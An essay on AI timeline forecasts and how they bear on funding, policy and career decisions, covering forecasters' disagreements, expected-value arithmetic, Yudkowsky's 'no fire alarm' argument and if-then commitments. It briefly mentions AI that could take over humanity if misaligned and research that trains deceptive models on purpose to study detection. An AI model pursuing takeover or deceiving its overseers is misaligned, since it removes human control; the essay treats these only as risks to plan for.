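# Do AI Timelines Matter for Decisions? Warning Signs, Priorities and Planning

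## What AI timelines are and when a forecast changes a decision

An AI timeline is a forecast of the arrival date, when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. People who fund research, write laws or choose careers consult such forecasts because their work often takes years to produce results, and the arrival of a sufficiently powerful AI in the meantime could make that work useless or far more important. In November 2026, some forecasters thought AI would probably take over all AI research during 2027, while at least one gave full automation a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Simple arithmetic can largely show how much this disagreement should matter to someone who has to choose now.

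### The level behind the date

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies the level of AI capability it refers to. The most common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, but writers set the threshold in different places. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses AGI for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it also calls top-expert-dominating AI. By looser definitions, AGI may already exist. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems qualify. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers below can sensibly discuss being inside it and prepare for that part of the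 route, but once they are in the mist, they can't say exactly when they entered.

For planning, Ord prefers a threshold defined by AI's effects. He uses transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global pace of technological progress. These could arrive years apart, and none is easy to measure. Ord still prefers this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and any results that come later will probably come in a badly disrupted world.

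Other forecasters track narrower milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "automated coder" exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. That is close to full automation of AI R&D, when AI does all the research and engineering that improves AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other events people put dates on, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Two people who quote different years may be forecasting different events.

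### Mode, median and interval

A timeline is best stated as a probability for each possible arrival year, and any single number leaves a lot out. For example, Ord's Forethought essay reports Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought 2028 was the most likely year (the mode) and that arrival by 2030 was as likely as not (the median). His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

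Those figures are consistent because the curve is lopsided. It rises steeply to a peak and then declines slowly over decades, so most of the probability falls after the most likely year. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress, and many people took the year in the title as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. News reports can be misread in the same way. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything) "may arrive as soon as next year". That phrase describes the early edge of a distribution, and a reader who takes it for the middle will plan badly.

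Ord's own forecast has the same shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. However, he is predicting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, whereas Kokotajlo is predicting the arrival of AI that matches top experts at cognitive tasks. The eight-year gap between their medians therefore reflects disagreement about both when AI becomes that capable and how long the world takes to change afterwards.

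### The forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts changed quickly over the year. By April, his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In July he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median for full automation of AI R&D was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The independent evaluator METR then estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4% in their most aggressive model forecast.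 On 10 November they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz thinks the superhuman AI researcher is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Ord's figures predate METR's report.

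The earliest of these forecasts need adjusting before they are used for planning. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and since August the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A planner needs a probability of arrival that accounts for possible pauses and treaties. If a planner thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a long pause, a conditional forecast of 50% by some date falls to 40%.

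### The test, with numbers

A forecast is decision-relevant when a plausible change in it would change which option is best. Applying that test means working out what each option is worth under each arrival date and weighting by the probabilities:

*Expected value of an option = the sum, over all arrival dates, of (probability of that date × value of the option if AI arrives then)*

The sum has to include the possibility that AI never reaches the level. A forecast supplies only the first factor. The second depends on the option, and it can vary with the date because a project may fail when time runs out and because the same effort may do more good in some futures than in others, a difference that writers on the subject call leverage.

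Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects, and either is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished. The quick one is worth 10 units and has a 95% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 9.5. The slow one is worth 15 units but takes six years. Its expected value is higher only if the chance that AI is at least six years away exceeds 9.5 ÷ 15, or about 63%.

Suppose the funder initially puts the chance at 70%. The slow project is then worth 10.5, which makes it the better choice by a small margin. If new evidence raises the chance to 90%, the slow project is worth 13.5 and the funder still chooses it. If the evidence lowers the chance to 50%, the slow project is worth 7.5 and the funder should switch. Both shifts are twenty points, but only the second changes the decision, because it takes the chance below 63%.

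Real forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even figure, a 63% chance of having six years. The next US presidential term ends in January 2033, about six years from December 2026. Ord reads Kokotajlo's earlier curve as giving a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next. The total is also 63%, by coincidence, but it is the chance of *not* having six years. The remaining 37% makes the slow project worth about 5.6, so the quick one is clearly better. Ord's own estimate is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Spreading the next 30 points evenly between 2031 and his median of 2038 adds a little over 4 points a year, which gives roughly a 28% chance of arrival by January 2033 and a 72% chance of having the time. The slow project is then worth 10.8 and is the better choice. It is also better on Erdil's numbers, which leave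 about 70% when treated in the same rough way. The quick project is better on even the most cautious version of the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues. That version gives a 35% chance of arrival before 2028, which leaves 65%, and the five further years in which AI could arrive would take that below 63%.

The example is simplified in a way that matters more now than it would have a few years ago. The 95% is itself a forecast, and if AI could arrive within months, the quick project may fail too. The slow project is the better choice when the chance of having six years is more than two-thirds of the chance of having time for the quick one. A funder who gave the quick project only a 50% chance of finishing should therefore back the slow one if the chance of having six years is above 33%. An arrival early enough to ruin both projects gives no reason to prefer either, so only the chance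 that AI arrives between the two finishing dates counts against the slow project.

We can judge how large a change in forecast is plausible from how much informed forecasters disagree and how far a single forecaster moves in a year. Both are currently large. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. A twenty-point swing in the chance of having six years is therefore quite plausible, and it could change any choice with a break-even point near the middle of the range.

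For many choices, no break-even point falls between the competing forecasts. If the slow project's value doubled to 30, the break-even point would drop to about 32%, below even the 37% on Kokotajlo's earlier curve. He and Ord would then recommend the same project, and the funder could choose it without resolving their dispute. Kokotajlo and Erdil similarly disagreed in their conversation over whether the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was about 20% or above 50%, but Patel reports that they agreed society needs a workable plan in either case.

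### Whether, when and how fast

People arguing about timelines often conflate three questions: whether AI will ever be transformative, when it will reach a given level of capability, and how fast it will advance once it is close to that level. They can agree on one and disagree on the others.

Someone might accept that AI will match top experts by 2030 and still doubt that it will change civilisation much. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, by contrast, expect the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo also argues, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise him, that freezing AI at its mid-2026 abilities would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over twenty years. In the formula, doubt about whether AI will be transformative puts weight on the case in which transformative AI never comes. That weight favours the slow project above,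 which would then have all the time it needs, and counts against a project whose only use is to prepare for transformative AI.

Forecasters disagree most sharply about speed. They call the advance from the first milestones to superintelligence "takeoff", and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts it as well as the dates of the milestones. The uncertainty is large even within that group. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, adjusted his simulated takeoffs by randomly capping the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs.

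Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, the improved AI finds further ways, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, and he describes Kokotajlo as above 50%. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding of faster progress towards automating AI research does not address the main doubt of people with long timelines. They mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, because they think progress there depends on things like gathering data in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a view.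 Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical of a fast takeoff.

The lag between expert-level AI and transformation can change the funder's choice even if the forecast date for expert-level AI stays the same. Suppose the slow project keeps its value until AI transforms the world, and take Kokotajlo's earlier curve for when AI matches top experts. If transformation follows within months, the quick project is still the better choice. If it lags by more than about three years, the chance of having six years before transformation rises above 63%, and the slow project becomes the better choice.

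## Yudkowsky's argument that no clear warning will come

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign of AGI's approach would win general agreement until AGI was already running. If he is right, anyone who waits for clear signs before acting will act too late. That includes a funder who can't tell whether the chance of having six years is nearer 37% or 72% and waits for the evidence to settle it.

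### Smoke and embarrassment

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then fed smoke in through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants, and in only three of those groups did anyone report the smoke. If people in groups behaved as they do alone, the chance of all three staying silent would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so someone should have reported it in nearly every group. Eight groups is a small sample, but according to an article from McGill University, a 2011 meta-analysis of about 7,700 participants firmly confirmed the broader finding that bystanders make people slower to act.

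Yudkowsky explains that each person hides their worry, glances at the others and sees only calm faces. He then points out that people leave when a fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He concludes that an alarm works mainly by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Nobody then looks foolish for walking out. In his view, many people who say they are too uncertain about AI to act are really afraid of looking foolish.

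The experiments don't quite establish that. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. 85% sought help when they thought they were the only witness, compared with 62% when they believed one other person was listening and 31% when they believed four were. The other listeners couldn't see them, so embarrassment doesn't explain the result well. Participants who had sat in the smoke also said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas". They may have been hiding their fear from themselves. Or other people's calm may have changed what they believed, in which case removing the embarrassment would not be enough to make them act.

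### Why the date stays hidden

The historical part of the argument rests on two well-known misjudgements. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Wright's figure as a thousand years and says the *New York Times* predicted a million years about ten weeks before the flight.) By Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

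Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years off. He claims that the phrase expresses a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the invention is two years away or fifty. His two famous cases show only that well-placed people sometimes say "decades" just before a breakthrough. To show that the remark carries no information, he would need to know how often people say it when a breakthrough is near and when it is far off, and he gives no such figures. Fermi's error is also milder than it sounds, since his 90% confidence left a one-in-ten chance of something that could lead to a bomb.

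Outsiders are even less able to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and most people judge by what they know themselves. Fermi could predict the reactor three months ahead because he was building it. Physicists outside the project could still have been saying it was decades away while it was running in a Chicago squash court. Yudkowsky thinks even insiders can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

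Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with today's tools. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole neural-network field could do about five years earlier. But companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still difficult, so work at the frontier will feel difficult until AGI arrives.

Yudkowsky argues that even an impressive result wouldn't clearly show that AGI is near, because the first impressive feats will come from the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned mostly that a computer could play championship chess without anything like general intelligence. A sceptic can therefore always reply that the task was easier than it looked, and will sometimes be right. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's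 Go program, reflected more general techniques than Deep Blue, but he didn't claim to know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

He also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant based this on any model. At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy). Programs then scored 50–60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80–90% within two years. A paper submitted within about six weeks of the conference reported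 a score of 70%.

That prediction held, though not by much. The two-year period had about a year left when Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017. In mid-2019, *WinoGrande*, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, reported a score of 90%. Anyone who had taken "not within two years" to mean "not for a long time" would have been badly wrong.

Yudkowsky's other evidence of missing models is a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked about every *task*, and their forecast gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap partly to respondents' sense of which answer is socially desirable. But the respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular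 jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and may simply have kept their final answer consistent with those estimates. Whatever the cause, a forecast that shifts by 77 years with the wording is a poor reason to postpone action.

### The cost of "later"

Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Someone with a real reason to wait would have a schedule of what to begin when. Yudkowsky suspects that people who put off work on AI alignment have no such schedule and are procrastinating.

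Yudkowsky also doesn't expect responses to improve when the signs get stronger. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution that is failing badly and obviously won't become competent after the next shock. For example, a country that guards every bank account with an unencrypted nine-digit number won't fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of them, because a country able to respond well would never have built such a system. Likewise, people who dismiss a warning thirty years ahead will probably mishandle one five years ahead. He had seen a similar pattern among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He therefore advised anyone intending to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to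 publish it even if it was bad.

Yudkowsky also offers a test for people who feel too unsure about when AGI will arrive to act now. They first imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years. They then imagine that everyone else believes this too and agrees that a certain policy is the right response. If backing the policy now feels much easier, he argues, their hesitation was not about the date.

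Imagining that everyone agrees is a good way to detect embarrassment, but it can also change how much an action would achieve. A grant to a researcher funds about the same research whether or not anyone else agrees with the funder, but a treaty limiting AI development does little for a country that signs it alone. A minister who feels readier to back the treaty in the imagined world may be reasoning well, because universal agreement would make the treaty worth more.

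How much warning is enough depends on how long the response takes. If clear signs can appear a year or two ahead, a company can safely wait for them before delaying a product, but the funder in the earlier example can't, because its project takes six years.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021), who had led the survey, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and rejected its central metaphor. She had no firm view on whether AGI would have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, but she objected that hardly anything, including fires, has one.

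Grace points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed put. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited until a fire warden in a vest told them what to do, then moved quickly. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals despite smoke and alarms. Grace isn't sure how far social pressure explains those deaths.

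She thinks that alarms, when they work, do so for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories have an authority behind them. They also give a cautious person something to point to besides their own fear. Most of these effects come in degrees. A survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gives AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, makes concern a little easier to voice, even if it doesn't reach everyone at once.

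Grace argues that people usually respond to danger through gradual escalation. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person goes to look, and each serious reply makes the next one easier. Her examples are mostly public risks. The nearest thing to an alarm for the ozone layer was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Smaller groups had been worried before the report, and several countries later banned the chemicals responsible. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA came about because a few scientists were concerned, and others opposed them to the end. Concern about climate change and Covid spread without any agreed threshold. Hiroshima is the best candidate for an unmistakable signal, but Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

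These cases count against the law of continued failure as a general rule, because governments that had ignored the ozone problem later acted on it. They are weaker evidence that gradual escalation is good enough. One critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky would agree that alarms are rare, and that Covid, Chernobyl and continuing global warming show the harm that results without them. Grace partly concedes this in a footnote, where she says she suspects that coordinated action on AI in particular will come too late. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether public concern can grow faster than AI advances.

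Grace also doubts that fear of seeming afraid is the whole problem. She finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation in front of a class, and neither would make her look frightened. She calls people "groupstruck" when being watched hampers them in any way. The group may not even be wrong, since people on their own may overreact, and the smoke in the experiment was harmless.

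Many of her remedies follow from this. People who are worried can say so early, which makes it easier for the next person, and can avoid laughing at other people's worries. Organisers can let people discuss a risk in pairs before asking them to speak in front of a room. Institutions can write their rules long before an emergency, when nobody is embarrassed to be cautious, and give someone the authority to enforce them. She also suggests building a fire alarm by choosing a measurable benchmark in advance and getting respected authorities to agree on what should happen when AI reaches it. She advises people to read the evidence and correct for a probable bias towards inaction, rather than act as if there were an emergency merely because no alarm will ever sound.

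### The evidence since 2017

Yudkowsky expected people to remain in roughly the same state of ignorance until very near the end. A commenter on his essay gave an idealized version of this idea, in which someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. If the chance of a 1 on each roll is *p*, the expected wait is 1/*p*, here 20 rolls. It is still 20 after any number of misses, including just before the roll that ends the game, so even a player who forecasts correctly gets no warning. Waiting for a better forecast is pointless in such a game, so the player should take any worthwhile precaution now.

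AGI forecasts have not followed this pattern. Ord's *Broad Timelines* includes a chart from 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years. The average would have stayed at 50 if forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance, as with the die, and fallen to 45 if they had kept to a fixed date. In the die's terms, they raised the yearly chance about tenfold, from 2% to 20%. Years without AGI can't explain that increase, because a player who doesn't know how many sides the die has should suspect more sides after each miss. Forecasters were responding to progress, or perhaps to one another.

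The movement is evidence against the die analogy and against the flat ignorance that Yudkowsky predicted. It doesn't refute him outright, because he allowed that very close to the end the signs might become so blatant that people could say without embarrassment that AGI was ten years away. Whether this exception applies now depends on how close the end is.

The meaning of "long" timelines has also changed. Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that "long" timelines had become "crazy short". Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within 30. By 2025, according to Ord, many of those opponents were themselves predicting 10 or 20 years. One reader of Toner's essay objected that this had happened only among people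 Toner knew in tech circles. Still, the burden of proof seems to have shifted among those who argue about timelines. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, says he has some conservative instincts about evidence but is no longer sure they favour long timelines, as they might have five or ten years earlier.

Concern now reaches well beyond those circles. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worry about AI can hardly be embarrassing when most people admit to it and can learn from published polls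 that others share it.

But neither question asked about a date, and someone can think AI is moving too fast and still expect AGI in 2100. The November 2026 forecasters, who follow the evidence closely, also still disagreed by more than a decade. People may keep disagreeing even after AGI arrives. Yudkowsky thought only AGI could pass one test researchers had set, which was to seem smart in conversation. Chatbots have since passed it for many users, and people now dispute whether AGI is already here. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether people would dare to worry, but so far he has been right that they would not agree on when AGI will arrive.

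### Alarms built in advance

People may not need to agree on a date if they can agree beforehand on what they will do when AI shows a particular ability. This is the idea behind if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky (2024) described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It is close to Grace's suggestion of building an alarm. A developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, the capability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both sign, since the most demanding measures apply only if it appears.

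Yudkowsky's challenge was to name a warning sign and also say how much time it would leave and which projects would be worth starting after it but not before. If-then commitments partly meet this challenge. A company can hold back a release quickly, and doing so makes sense only once there is something dangerous to release. But securing a model against theft or learning to test it properly can take years, so that work has to begin before the trigger. If-then commitments also don't show how much time is left before more powerful systems arrive.

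Someone has to decide whether a trigger has gone off, and the old dispute can return over that decision. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In November 2026, in an amended S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

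This alarm was based on a forecast. That has an advantage, because a threshold that required observed proof might leave too little time to respond, as Yudkowsky feared. But people can keep disputing a forecast. Outsiders are poorly placed to check this one, so they had to decide how far to trust the better-informed people who raised the alarm. METR, the evaluator whose estimate had come five days earlier, had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

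Anthropic's threshold also binds only Anthropic. A rival can read the same filing, doubt the forecast and carry on. For the threshold to work like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, other developers and governments would have to agree in advance on who may declare that it has been met and what each of them must then do.

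## Which decisions depend on the date, and which do not

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky had to decide how highly his foundation, Open Philanthropy, should rank the risks of advanced AI among the causes it might fund. A modest and very rough forecast was enough for him to make AI a top priority. Other decisions need a much more exact forecast, and some need hardly any.

### A one-in-ten chance

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He had seen no data or argument that justified confidence about the date.

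In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained that he thought the stakes were so much higher in AI than in the foundation's US policy work that AI would rank above it even after a discount for the 90% chance that it wouldn't matter within 20 years. He also considered 20 years urgent by a philanthropist's standards, because new fields and institutions grow slowly. If the chance of AI mattering within that time had been negligible, he would still have funded work on it but ranked it lower. So the forecast affected how much senior staff time AI received that year, but probably not whether it received any.

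In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky mentioned the view that even a 0.1% chance of living in history's most important century would justify much of the same work, but said he wasn't sure it would. This suggests that his break-even probability is between 0.1% and 10%, although he didn't calculate one and the two figures cover different periods.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, part of his 2021 "Most Important Century" series, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The 2036 figure is nearly the same as the one he gave in 2016. Kokotajlo, Ord and Erdil would now all give better than even odds within 20 years, so a foundation that accepts Karnofsky's reasoning can rank AI highly without deciding which of them is right. Karnofsky's own foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has a fund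 called Navigating Transformative AI. Rosenfeld, who wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI*, helps to run it.

A foundation that gives AI a high priority still has to decide what to fund. Karnofsky found that many actions would help if AI developed in one way and do harm if it developed in another. In 2022 he suggested "AI strategy nearcasting", which means working out what to do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He imagined a company that could build it within a year and could delay release by 6 to 24 months for safety. Such a world is easier to picture than one 30 years away, and it leaves the least time to react. Planners can then ask which conclusions would change if AI took longer. Karnofsky acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures, and he expected transformative AI to arrive less abruptly than in his scenario.

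Holden Karnofsky ended his 2021 series with a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to recommend. By July 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, he could list 39 projects, such as training deceptive models on purpose to learn how to detect them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalled that in 2016 people could do theory, raise awareness or build a community, and they rarely knew whether any of it worked. Many of the 39 projects give results quickly, so their value depends less on the date.

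He also suggested watching AI's ability to do AI research and committing to act when it reaches a set level. This ability is easier to measure than, say, skill at designing robots, because AI companies try every day to automate their own research, and nobody was testing robot design with the same effort.

### Work that is useful on any date

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people were probably overrating research and discussion about timelines. He accepted that someone one year from AGI should act differently from someone a hundred years from it, but he thought the list of useful actions stays much the same within a more reasonable range. Developers should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate on safety, competent people should join companies and governments, and governments should start serious regulation. Much of this is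 worth doing for current systems alone.

Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much. Someone still had to study each system's risks, some of which he thought nobody could have foreseen, and persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts.

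This is one insider's recollection, and it mostly concerns work that can't be done until a system exists. A forecast is more useful for work that must begin years earlier. Brundage's "reasonable range" has also shifted. His example was that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. Some forecasters now expect full automation of AI R&D in about a year, which is close to one of the extremes he set aside.

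The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Brundage that the date matters a great deal to anyone spending very large sums on things like funding a preferred AI company, investing in chip production or paying for political campaigns, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. Suppose a purchase would do $20 billion worth of good if AGI arrived within ten years and none otherwise. At a 10% chance of arrival it is worth up to $2 billion, and at 20% up to $4 billion. If the price is $3 billion, it is worth buying at 20% but not at 10%. Brundage conceded that funding a company or buying computing power might be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he knew, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote his post. He still thought such spending could make sense on longer timelines, because it might also shape norms and public attitudes.

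Shulman added that timelines reduce the value of slow projects in other fields. If the median forecast for AGI is 20 years, a technology that takes 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its importance, because the chance that AGI arrives first is above 50%. The exact reduction depends on how the forecast spreads probability across the years. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a 20-year median would leave a 35% chance that it had not arrived within 30 years, and a 40-year median would leave 59%. This assumes that AGI would make the technology worthless, for instance by inventing something better within months.

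That assumption suits some good causes better than others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that AI might overtake today's cancer research in the 2030s but could not bring back a child who dies of malaria this year. Karnofsky said he lost interest in scientific bets that might take 50 years to pay off, since anyone willing to accept such odds could work on AI instead. He didn't apply this reasoning to GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. People had told him it would be "completely nuts" to work there if he understood AI, but he thought their advice had turned out to be bad, partly because GiveWell's success later helped AI safety.

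### How long the alternative takes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more precise version of the case against timelines in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022). He estimated that alignment researchers would need about 18 months to build their best current idea into a system, run basic tests and deploy it. He thought the true figure was probably under six months, but allowed for projects running late. If AGI is further off than 18 months, he argued, they should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100.

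He put the limit for recruitment and training at about five years. An organisation with less time should hire an experienced person who can contribute now, even one with little room to improve. With more time, it can take on a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study.

Both figures follow from the principle that a date matters only if AI might arrive before people could finish what they would otherwise do. When a commenter asked what would follow if deployment took five years, Wentworth said he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. He gave a similar answer about buying up chip companies. Suppliers would raise prices within months and increase production in perhaps two years, and new firms would enter the market in about five, so the plan would look clearly good only if AGI was about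 five years away.

In 2022 Wentworth said that most forecasters were very confident AI would not take off within 18 months. As of November 2026, forecasters are no longer that confident. By Wentworth's rule, alignment researchers therefore now have to consider the date of takeoff when they choose between deploying their best current methods and looking for better ones.

Some of Wentworth's readers doubted the rule itself. One argued that certain research, such as work on defining what an agent is, produces useful results only after a long period of work. Wentworth disagreed, because he expects the most valuable theoretical progress to come from problems that block many approaches at once, so solving any one of them should help with something soon. If he is wrong, a theorist with ten years should choose different problems from one with thirty. Another reader, jacob_cannell, thought the limit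 for careers was nearer ten years than five, because scientists tend to make the early contributions to a breakthrough and engineers the late ones. In this commenter's view, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important theory already exists and a new theorist would arrive too late.

Daniel Paleka, another researcher, objected that the date helps predict what kind of AI will be dangerous. If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably resemble current systems. If it takes 10 to 30 years, it may have a different architecture, and methods for understanding the inner workings of today's models may fail on it. Karnofsky reasoned the same way in 2016. He had doubted that early technical work would be relevant to transformative AI, but changed his mind partly because that concern is weaker if such AI arrives within 20 years.

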